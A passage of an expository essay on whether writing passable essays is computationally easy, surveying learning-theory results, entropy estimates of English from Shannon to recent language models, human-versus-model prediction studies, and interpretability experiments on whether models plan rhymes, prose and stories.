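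The low bar for success was meant to strengthen the theorem, but it makes the theorem harder to believe when applied to text. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems don't meet even this bar. But if 100 of a model's 50,000 tokens would be plausible at some point in an essay, guessing finds one 0.2% of the time, and language models do far better. This can't refute a theorem about situations that grow without limit, but it suggests that ordinary text isn't the kind of distribution that makes the puzzle hard.

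People can follow almost any procedure with pencil and paper, so human behaviour does include some ciphers. Guerzhoy doubts that this repairs the proof. Learning may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, learning is impossible, but a person without the key couldn't predict the output either, so this failure would hardly make a model unlike a human. People also encipher so little of what they write that a model could fail on all the enciphered text and still do far better than chance overall.

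Guerzhoy's taxonomy also includes a less convincing argument, based on the existence of language users. If producing them were intractable, the argument goes, then either the usual assumptions of complexity theory are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. But evolution had to solve the problem only once, and a single case can be easy even if the general problem is hard. Guerzhoy makes the same point against the Ingenia theorem.

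### Generating a language without identifying it

Another branch of learning theory studies whether the examples contain enough information to learn from, regardless of computing time. It treats a language as a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The learner sees strings from the language one at a time and is never shown a string labelled as a mistake.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked when such a learner can eventually settle on a correct description of the language, and found that it often can't. Even the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise, are too varied a family for it to learn. Many people took such results as evidence that children must start out with strong expectations about grammar.

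In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan gave the learner an easier goal that is closer to what a language model does. It only has to produce new strings that belong to the language. They proved that this is possible in principle for any list of infinite languages, even an endless list. For each list, there is a generator that eventually produces only valid strings it hasn't seen before.

An example with numbers shows why this is easier. Suppose the hidden set is either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some lower limit upwards, such as −7, −6, −5 and so on. A generator can add 1 to the largest number it has seen and always be right. A learner that has to *identify* the set has no method that always works. If it decides after some number of examples that there is no lower limit, there may be one just below the smallest number so far, and no later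 example will correct the mistake. If it never decides this, it fails when there is no limit.

Once the generator in this example has seen a positive number, it never produces a negative one again, even if half the set is negative. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, mention later proofs that a generator can't in general learn to cover everything in the language, though it can cover a substantial share. So fluency alone is weak evidence that a machine has worked out the grammar or has a human writer's range, since it could write flawless sentences forever without either.

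### How many examples generation can take

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general theorem sets no limit on how many examples the generator may need. Arenas and colleagues look for such limits when the language comes from a known, finite set of candidates.

The difficulty comes from finite overlaps between candidate languages. Suppose two candidates are both infinite but have exactly 1,000 strings in common. If a learner has seen only those 1,000, any new string it produces will be wrong for at least one of the candidates. One more example would identify the language, because only one of the two can contain it. In general, the learner needs one more example than the number of strings in the largest finite overlap among any of the candidates. An infinite overlap causes no difficulty, because it always contains another string the learner can safely produce.

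Finite overlaps can be enormous even for simple kinds of language:

| Kind of language | What defines it | Examples a generator may need |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free | Rules for nesting phrases inside phrases, as in balanced parentheses | No computable limit, even with two candidates |
| Regular | A machine with a fixed number of states | Double exponential in the number of candidates |
| Locally threshold testable | Counts of short substrings, up to some maximum | Exponential |
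| Non-erasing pattern | A template whose blanks take any non-empty string | At least exponential |

For context-free languages, Arenas and colleagues construct two grammars from an arbitrary computer program. The only strings that fit both grammars are complete records of the program's run. Each grammar checks half of the transitions between steps. Each step is followed by a separator that can take either of two forms, so a program that stops after *t* steps gives 2*ᵗ* common strings. A 300-step run gives more common strings than there are atoms in the observable universe. If someone could always calculate how many examples are enough, they could also work out how long the program might run before stopping, and so whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program stops.

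For regular languages, the number of examples needed at least has a computable limit. With four candidate languages, that number can exceed 2 to the power of *n*⁴, while the machines that recognise the languages grow only in proportion to *n*. At *n* = 10, 2 to the power of *n*⁴ has 3,011 digits. Non-erasing patterns are among the few interesting families that a learner *can* identify in Gold's sense, but this doesn't guarantee that it can generate from them after a reasonable number of examples.

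These results limit language models much less than one might think from the numbers. A learner gets stuck only if every example so far lies in the overlap, and the definition lets an opponent choose examples to make that happen. Nobody compiles a body of English text this way. The candidate languages are also artificial, and in the context-free case they exist only to encode the runs of programs. The definition also requires the learner to make no errors after a fixed number of examples, so a model that wrote one ungrammatical sentence in a thousand would count as a failure.

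Arenas and colleagues show that a task being possible in the limit implies very little about whether it is possible in practice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem therefore can't explain why language models work. Part of the explanation must be the particular languages people use and the examples available.

### The shortest program that reaches a given score

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how much of the difficulty remains after a model has been trained, which neither approach does. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all of its abilities in *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on a very large body of general text, and that later training on smaller, chosen sets of examples only brings these abilities out.

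They define a task by its inputs, how likely each input is, and a rule that scores the outputs. The *task complexity* at a given score is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score on average. They also define this quantity for programs that can read a pretrained model's parameters, without counting those parameters toward the program's length. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information about the task that the model contains. This definition suits writing better than the circuit classes do, because a scoring rule can give high scores to many different answers. A panel of teachers could score essays, for example.

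Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried three kinds of program. The first contained a compressed prompt, the second contained compressed training examples and began by training the model further on them, and the third contained a small set of additional parameters. They counted all of this material toward the program's length, but not standard software libraries. They used three open models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

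Without any such help, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school arithmetic problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. In translation from English to French, 499 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a scale that measures overlap with human translations. The best scores on following instructions required slightly over a megabyte.

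The arithmetic scores depended on pretraining. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter network random parameters instead, none of their programs got it above 1.1% on the arithmetic problems, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. But a model can have an ability and still need a long program to bring it out. The smallest model's arithmetic score stopped rising only when the program was about 6.2 gigabytes long, roughly the size of the model itself. After the developers' further training, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. That training had included practice material for the same arithmetic and instruction tests, which may account for part of the effect.

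These numbers measure how short a program for a task can be *given* a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues couldn't measure how long the programs would have to be without one. The 32-billion-parameter model sets an upper limit, because a program could include it. At 16 bits per parameter, that is about 64 gigabytes, over a hundred million times the 545 bytes. A much shorter program for school arithmetic may well exist. Program length also doesn't measure computing time, and the 545 bytes don't include the terabytes of text used in pretraining or the work of finding the right bytes.

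None of the tests involved essays. If essays behave similarly, a pretrained model would need little more than the assignment and a few examples to write a passable one, and nearly all the information it used would come from its parameters.

The result also depends on how good the essay has to be. On the arithmetic problems, raising the largest model's score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program of up to 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as long as the first one, and even longer programs added little. Similarly, a model that writes decent school essays from a short prompt could need a much longer program to write expert prose.

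### Worst cases and the language people use

A worst-case proof shows that a method fails on at least one member of a family of problems, but that member need not be English. There is some reason to think it isn't, because a natural language survives only if each new generation, mostly as small children, can learn it from the examples around them.

This reasoning applies better to grammar and everyday speech than to writing. A text can state the result of a long computation, such as the answer to a huge sum or a verdict that took a judge months to reach, without showing any of the steps. Some of these results may be as hard to learn from the text alone as a cipher. School essays contain few of them, but a work of original research may consist mostly of them.

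The proofs imply that no fast method can learn everything, so a method that learns English well must have built-in tendencies that suit English. Guerzhoy gives a similar example, the convolutional network, whose design makes it unusually good at learning from photographs. Wolfram was right to treat ChatGPT's success as a discovery about essays, but the discovery is limited to transformers trained on a vast amount of text. A different learner might be unable to learn to write the same essays. Success with English also does not guarantee that the same network will learn another subject.

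A theorem about human writing itself would require a mathematical description of what people write. Trained language models are currently the closest thing to such a description.

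## What the statistics of text show about how predictable writing is

Anyone who knows English well has absorbed much of its statistics. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used this knowledge in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a reader guess a text one letter at a time, and from the guesses he estimated how much uncertainty remains about each letter once the preceding text is known. His estimate was about one bit per letter, roughly a fifth of what it would be if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely. Language models have since given similar estimates. English is therefore very predictable, but it is less clear that this makes it easy to write.

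### Shannon's guessing game

A *bit* is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A choice among eight equally likely options has three bits of uncertainty, since three tosses can settle it. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, and *entropy* is the average of this quantity over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The *entropy rate* of a text is the average uncertainty about its next character, given all the text before it.

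Shannon used an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits. A 1,000-word essay has about 6,000 characters, so it would carry about 28,500 bits. The number falls as the predictor takes more of English into account:

| What the predictor uses | Bits per character | Bits in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.75 | 28,500 |
| How common each letter is | 4.03 | 24,200 |
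| The letter before | 3.32 | 19,900 |
| The two letters before | 3.1 | 18,600 |
| How common each word is | 2.14 | 12,800 |
| The 100 or so letters before (human guesses) | 0.6 to 1.3 | 3,600 to 7,800 |

Shannon calculated the upper rows from frequency tables. Nobody had such tables for longer stretches of text, so he had readers guess the letters instead. In one passage, a reader allowed one guess per letter got 89 out of 129 right. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text has more ways to continue. In another version, the reader kept guessing until the letter was right. Of 102 symbols, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than five.

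To convert guesses to bits, Shannon imagined that the reader had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the number of guesses each letter took, the twin could recover the whole text, so these counts contain the same information as the letters. Most of the counts are 1, so they take few bits to write down. The number of bits they take is an upper limit on the entropy of the text.

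The guess counts don't give the exact number of bits per letter, because different texts can produce the same counts. Suppose the first guess is right 75% of the time and the second guess is right otherwise. Every letter could be a choice between two options with probabilities of 75% and 25%, which gives 0.81 bits per letter. Or half the letters could be certain and the other half coin tosses, which gives an average of 0.5. Shannon's lower limit comes from the second case.

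A reader who had the preceding text guessed 80 of 100 sampled letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson correctly on the first try, which gave limits of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for the entropy. Shannon concluded that the entropy is "of the order of one bit per letter". At that rate, the essay comes to about 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes. The measurement was rough because the samples were few and people aren't ideal guessers. Newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were also generally somewhat harder to guess than ordinary literary prose.

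Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets at odds of 27 for 1. A player who bets half their capital on the correct letter ends up with 13.5 times as much. The growth of the player's capital therefore shows how much probability they gave to the letters that appeared, while guesses show only how they ranked the letters.

Even 6,000 bits can pick out one essay from 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ equally likely ones, a number with 1,807 digits. But there are 27⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 6,000 letters and spaces, a number with 8,589 digits, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

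### Estimates from language models

A language model gives the probability of each possible next token, so no guessing is needed. The model's average bits per token on a human-written text is the mean of −log₂ of the probability it gave each actual token. This is an upper limit on the true entropy, because no predictor can average fewer bits than that.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, did this with four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. With 100 characters of context, the averages were within Shannon's limits. Shannon had inferred from his results that the entropy levels off at about that length. But in web text, it kept falling as the context grew to roughly 10,000 characters, which is longer than the whole essay, and showed no sign of leveling off. In poetry, the entropy was higher and did seem to level off.

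Part of the fall comes from a growing number of tokens that are almost certain. Some of these are probably names and phrases the text has already used. To predict them, a model has to find the earlier passage but may not have to compute much from it. So a text in which the last page depends on the first doesn't necessarily take many steps in sequence.

Another possible explanation is that a longer passage shows more exactly what kind of text it is. Scheibner and colleagues infer that, if this explains the whole decline, the words carry less than half a bit per character once the kind of text is fixed. That would be under 3,000 bits for the essay. The researchers also counted pairs of characters directly and found weak correlations between characters thousands of positions apart, so the long reach of the context isn't just an oddity of the models. One of the models, which they trained themselves,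 learned to use nearby text quickly and distant text much more slowly.

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), Zhong, Sivan and colleagues tried to explain where the number comes from. Using a model with 70 billion parameters, they measured 2.56 *nats* per token on 925 stories from Reddit. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so this is 3.69 bits per token, the uncertainty of a choice among about 13 equally likely tokens. At that rate, an essay of 1,300 tokens contains about 4,800 bits. At their figure of 3 to 4 characters per token, the rate is 0.92 to 1.23 bits per character. Scheibner and colleagues found 4 to 5 characters per token for their models and texts, which would make the rate per character slightly lower.

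Their explanation treats a text as a tree of meaning. The main idea breaks into a few parts, each part into smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens. In the model, each piece of text splits into at most four smaller pieces at random places. A text of 1,000 tokens can make the first split in about 168 million ways, which is 27 bits of uncertainty, and the later splits add more. Over a long text, the total averages about 2.5 nats (3.6 bits) per token, almost the same as the measured value.

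Zhong and colleagues had already proposed the number four for human memory of stories, and it also best fitted the sizes of the pieces when a language model divided the stories by meaning, so the number wasn't chosen just to produce the match. By the same test, the best number was two or three for children's stories and six for modern poetry, and the measured entropy rose in the same order.

But the tree records only where the pieces begin and end. A writer could rename every character in a story without moving a split, so the splits cannot account for all of the uncertainty. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out word choice, grammar and knowledge of the world, and they claim only that the organisation of meaning is a major part of the entropy. Even that claim seems tentative, because they studied four kinds of text and used a language model to divide them.

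Models may write more predictable text than people do. For *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) had 18 models write essays totalling roughly 100 million words on topics such as countries, apples and mammals. The essays had an estimated entropy of 0.57 to 0.62 bits per word, depending on the settings, compared with 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for transcribed speech.

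These figures are too unreliable to settle the matter. The method used at most six symbols of context and extrapolated from there. Under some settings the estimate came out below zero, which is impossible, while Shannon's estimate implies five or six bits per word. Making the program pick tokens more randomly also made little difference, although one would expect it to raise the entropy. The models all answered nearly the same request on a narrow range of topics, while the human texts came from many genres, so the essays would probably have been more repetitive whoever wrote them.

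### People against models at prediction

Early comparisons of people and language models favoured the models, but the margin depended on the study's design. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) asked 50 people to guess each of the 5,113 words in the transcript of a half-hour podcast, showing them the ten words before it. The average person got 28% right, while always guessing "the" would have scored 6%. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, got 36%. But the most popular guess among the 50 people was right about 37% of the time, so as a group they did as well as the model.

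Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked people to guess the next token, rather than the next word, in passages from the web. The 60 participants made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap may have come from tokens that split words in strange places, since it was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words.

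Models produce probabilities, not just a best guess, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second game. They showed 54 people a passage with two candidate tokens, the real one and one from a small version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be real. They used the answers to estimate how much probability people would give the real token out of all 50,000 possible tokens. People did worse than the small model on this measure too. This result is less certain, because most people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence and some participants found the scoring rules hard to follow.

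These models are now very old, and the gap has grown since. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, describe how the growing gap became a problem for psychologists who use language models to study reading. People read predictable words faster. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also explained reading speeds better, but then the relationship reversed, because newer models easily predict words that slow human readers down.

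Oh and Linzen attribute this mainly to memory. Readers can predict the end of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" only if they know it was Tupelo, and a model is more likely to have that fact stored. Models can also retrieve the exact wording of a passage from many pages earlier. When a text repeats itself, they give the repeated words probabilities close to 100%, while people have forgotten much of the wording. Some of the evidence for the role of long-term memory is only correlational, but if the explanation is right, much of the models' lead would come from looking things up, and it would be little evidence of how deeply they compute.

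A model that predicts text well may also not choose words as people do. People complete the same sentence in different ways, and *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia, 2024) found that GPT-2, ChatGPT and a third model reproduced this variation rather poorly. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) still describes the differences between models and people as meaningful.

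People wrote more coherently than GPT-2 even though they were worse at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones.

### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, took this difference much further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued against the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. One of his examples is a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors.

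Suppose the writer of the list picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them. The line then reads "8633, 89, 97". Anyone who has read only as far as 8633 has to factor it to predict the rest. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime in turn, which takes 24 divisions because 89 is the 24th prime. With primes of 300 digits, a computer can still do the multiplication in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to get the factors back from the product.

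The factors in this list have almost no entropy. Once the product is given, only one pair of primes fits, so an ideal predictor would be certain of them. Entropy is the uncertainty left for a predictor with unlimited time to compute. Experiments measure how well a particular person or model predicts, so a regularity that is too hard for that predictor to compute looks like randomness in the results.

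If the list gave the factors first, each line would have the same total entropy, but predicting the product would take just one multiplication. Shannon noticed something similar in ordinary English when he had a reader guess the letters of a passage backwards. The reader found this much harder than guessing forwards but scored almost as well, getting 66 letters out of 101 right on the first guess compared with 70 forwards. Mathematically, the entropy is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the extra effort.

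Other texts also record the outcome of a long process that the predictor cannot see. Yudkowsky's examples include the results sections of scientific papers, news stories about events nobody could have foreseen, and text that people polished for hours but a model has to predict in one forward pass per token. Even nonsense is harder to predict than to write. A person making up random words can say "mongo" for no reason, but a predictor has to work out why it would be "mongo" and not something else. The more recent essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same case against treating the smartest human writer as an upper limit.

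The argument shows that the goal of prediction isn't capped at human ability, but not how close a model will get to that goal. In an example from the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, you play rock paper scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the cipher, while winning a third of the time takes no skill. Similarly, lists of large primes are so rare that a model could fail on all of them with almost no effect on its average score, so limited capacity is better used on other text.

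Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that prediction could eventually produce systems much smarter than people, but replied that the *loss function*, the score that training tries to improve, doesn't determine how a model does its most useful thinking. A model might work out how a news story will end in order to predict the text. Or it might predict, step by step, how a person would reason about the story, and reach the ending that way. In the second case, the model's ability depends on having learned the steps that people write down. Christiano expected each approach to be better in some ways and thought that only evidence could show which matters more. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training language models with predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next. Even if this theory is correct,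 it doesn't explain how a person plans an essay.

A review posted under Yudkowsky's essay calls the question of what a purely predictive model could do "academic in 2024", because companies also train models on artificial text and on human feedback about their answers. Training on feedback is closer to the writer's task than to the predictor's, since a model can get a good rating for any good answer, not only the one a particular person wrote.

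A passable ChatGPT essay shows only that the model found one acceptable continuation after another, so it doesn't support Wolfram's claim that language is easier to predict than people thought. Tests on text that people wrote provide the evidence about prediction. They do show that language is very predictable, though they can't distinguish what is truly random from what is too hard for the model to work out.

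### How much is left to choose

*Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* (Futrell and Hahn, 2025) gives a better reason to think that ordinary language is easy to predict. It measured the *predictive information* of languages, which is the amount of information about the past that any predictor must use to predict the future. Predictive information is different from the entropy rate. Fair coin tosses have an entropy rate of one bit per toss but no predictive information, because past tosses don't help predict future ones. If a random string of 1,000 bits repeats forever, its entropy rate is zero, but a predictor has to remember all 1,000 bits.

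Futrell and Hahn compared real languages with scrambled versions. In all 61 languages whose words they tested, the real order of sounds required less predictive information than the scrambled one. The noun endings of five languages also required less than most scrambled alternatives. Futrell and Hahn suggest that languages developed this way because people have a limited capacity for prediction. This supports Wolfram's view that language has regularities that are easy to exploit, at least within words and short phrases.

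We can infer much less from it about whole essays. Predictive information is the total number of bits by which a predictor with limited context falls short of one with unlimited context, so even a small shortfall per character matters if it persists. For example, a shortfall of 0.05 bits per character over 5,000 characters adds 250 bits. Predictive information also measures how much a predictor has to store, not how much computation it has to do with what it stores. For example, the number 8,633 can be stored in 14 bits, but factoring it takes further computation.

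Low entropy therefore limits how much a writer has left to choose, but it doesn't limit how much work it takes to choose correctly. (Neither does the shortest-program measure from learning theory.) A writer who picks "large" over "big" may supply one bit. A mathematician who must end the sentence "The conjecture is" with "true" or "false" also supplies about one bit, possibly after ten years of work. In a school essay on a familiar topic, most of the 6,000 bits probably come from choices like the first, where either word would do. In original research, nearly all of the work may go into a few bits.

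## What experiments inside models show about planning

The statistics of text measure how well a model predicts, but not whether its choice of a word depends on a plan for the rest of the sentence. A language model adds one token at a time, so it may pick whatever fits the words just before it. If so, its success would mean that passable writing needs little foresight. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, initially guessed that Claude wrote rhyming verse in roughly this way, word by word "without much forethought", and dealt with the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

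In 2023 the blogger Steve Newman gave a reason to expect this in *Process vs. Product*. A model trained on books gets the finished text but none of the drafting behind it. Its training data probably includes the Sherlock Holmes stories, but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle worked out the plots. Someone writing a textbook may notice that one chapter relies on an idea meant for a later one, and then needs to change the outline rather than add another word. Newman compared this to long multiplication. Schools teach children the procedure instead of just showing them answers, and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, failed in all ten attempts to multiply 3,523 by 5,573.

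A short text can take a long time to write. *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2026) compares a poem that took a human poet months with one a language model produced in a few seconds from the same prompt. But a model can run many forward passes in a few seconds, and training on finished texts can teach it some foresight. For example, a model predicts "an" in "She is an accountant" better if it has already selected "accountant".

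### Reading a plan and changing it

Researchers look for plans in the lists of numbers that a transformer keeps for its tokens, and they do so in two ways.

The first is *probing*. Researchers collect the numbers from many runs and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to guess from them a word that the model wrote later. If the probe beats chance, the numbers contain information about that word, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model isn't planning. A probe can also infer the later word itself. If the numbers record that a line of verse ended in "fright", the probe can learn that "night" often ends the next one, even if the model hasn't made that inference.

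The second, *intervention*, is the only one that can show that a model uses a plan. Researchers change the numbers inside the model while it is running, then let it continue writing. If they replace the pattern for "rabbit" with the one for "green" and the line then ends in "green", the pattern must have influenced the ending.

Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if the model's internal pattern for a future word has two effects. The pattern must cause the model to write that word (*forward planning*), and it must shape the words in between so that they lead up to that word (*backward planning*). A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already have a pattern for "Austin", but it would write "is" next in any case, so there is no backward planning. "Someone who handles financial records is" is a better test because the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant".

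They ran this test on Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing the pattern for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying it corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes. Some models could work out the upcoming noun or number but still got the word before it wrong, as in "there are 1 dog".

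### Rhyming couplets

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had broken the model's internal activity down into *features*, patterns that each respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the plan had affected the wording of the whole line as well as its ending.

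The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. So their first guess was wrong, at least for these poems. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model didn't always plan or their tool missed some plans, and outsiders couldn't check which because the model isn't public.

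In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) devised a test that needs fewer resources and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and subtracted one average from the other. They then used a technique called *steering*, adding 1.5 times this difference to the model's activations at a single token near the end of a new first line.

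To measure forward planning, researchers counted how often the second line ended in the new rhyme they had steered the model towards. In all but the weakest models, this happened about as often as the model rhymed without steering. To measure backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" leads naturally to "trick". If lines written for an "-ick" rhyme get "-ick" endings more often than other lines do, the model must have been building towards the rhyme. All 23 models beat chance on this measure, and steered lines led to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led to the original one.

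Hanna and Ameisen found less backward planning in their Qwen models. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the words in the original line did. The models seemed to start the second line with little planning and to retrieve the rhyme from the first line only near the end.

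The two results may be compatible. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the earlier words in the line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second could indicate the rhyme. The Qwen models may slightly adjust the earlier words in a line to lead up to its rhyme.

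A change at the last word of the first line is also ambiguous. If the line ends in "brick" and researchers shift the numbers there towards "rain", the model may continue as if it had read "rain". It doesn't need a stored plan for this, since it can go back to that word to find the rhyme. The line break is a better place to test, because it contains nothing about the rhyme unless the model has put it there. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two of the model sizes that Maar and colleagues tested, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

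Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied this difference in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". Then they copied the numbers at one position from the second run into the first, a method called *patching*. After one successful patch, the line following "fright" read "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they patched all layers at once.

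| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in all four of these models, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information to produce the rhyme. In the other 13 models, patching the activations at the line break changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. Size alone can't explain this difference, since the largest Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B.

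The experiment used only five pairs of first lines, so the exact rates are uncertain. When Ma and Rui patched only the most effective layer of Gemma-3-27B, the rate was 63%, with a margin of error from 48% to 78%. But the gap between this model and the others is far too large to be due to chance, and steering gave similar results. Ma and Rui also traced the effect to five *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that fetch information from other tokens. Patching only the rhyme information these heads carried to the line break changed the rhyme 57% of the time.

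Most of the open models therefore seem to refer back to the first line as they write, rather than selecting a rhyme at the line break and storing it. This still allows some foresight, because a model can recompute at each token where the line has to end.

### Prose and longer texts

A couplet requires planning at most a dozen words ahead. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break, whereas an essay can run to over a thousand tokens. The first line of a couplet also determines the rhyme, and nothing similarly constrains the last word of a paragraph.

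Plans for particular words are much harder to find in prose. When Ma and Rui had models continue ordinary text, their probes became less accurate with each additional token of distance. Eight tokens ahead, they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that prepare a whole phrase. Steering with them in simple children's stories made the models write phrases such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream" and adjust the earlier words to fit. But such features had appeared in only a small minority of the couplets, and they covered phrases rather than whole lines.

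Topics are easier to detect. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from the numbers inside a small Llama model at the paragraph break. The method that did better on topics produced text on a related subject 76% of the time, compared with 4% for text generated blindly. Overall, the reconstructions resembled the real paragraph about as much as a continuation written from its first five tokens, and they rarely got more than basic details right.

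The same researchers also tried to decode an outline of the whole text before the model had written any of it. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but this is weak evidence of a plan because the prompt already gives the subject. Only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal details with the real one. In a test of a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, the topic of the second paragraph was barely detectable in the model's internal numbers until it reached the paragraph break.

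In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for plans at the level of plot. They had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. Another language model marked the main events in each story and labelled them by whether they changed something within a character, between characters or in the world around them. Probes could predict the type of an event at least four events ahead better than guesses based on how often each type occurred overall. But their advantage over predictors that had only the text so far was reliable only for the next event, which began on average about 60 words (344 characters) later. Beyond that, the probes may have picked up no more than a careful reader could infer from the story so far.

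Jung and colleagues also steered the OLMo model as it wrote stories. Steering towards events between characters raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away from them lowered it by 24. The probes had also worked well on Gemma, but steering that model in either direction reduced the share at higher strengths, and much of the text broke down. Because the steering continued throughout each story, the OLMo result doesn't show that the model had planned a particular event in advance.

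These experiments are decent evidence that models can produce passable prose without a detailed unwritten plan for the whole text. If they can, passable prose doesn't require one, which supports Wolfram's view of the school essay. But researchers can't rule out hidden plans altogether, since a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form. The open models tested are also much smaller than the best commercial ones, and in some of the experiments planning increased with size.

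How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that information about later tokens faded quickly in text generated from grammar rules, but stayed strong when a model had to find a path through a network. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that in problems with many steps, models had almost no information about the final answer when they began to write out their reasoning. Models sometimes had rough information about the answer early on, mainly in questions that depended more on meaning than on a chain of steps.

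Some of the direction probably comes from the text the model has already written. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes a task in which models generated random samples. Information about future tokens dropped sharply with distance, but became much stronger as the models produced more output. If prose works similarly, an essay's first paragraphs partly determine the rest, whether or not the model had a plan when it wrote them.

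### Outlines and revision

Developers now train some models to plan long pieces in a chain of thought before writing them. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) compares two models, one that had to think in writing before answering and one that answered directly. Training rewarded both for the quality of the finished text, as scored by another model. The one that thought first scored close to zero early on but eventually overtook the other, and its planning grew longer as training went on. *R2-Write* (2026) extends this to revision. The model first learned from constructed examples of reflecting on a draft and changing it. It was then rewarded for a good final text and, only if the text was good enough, for how it had used reflection and revision.

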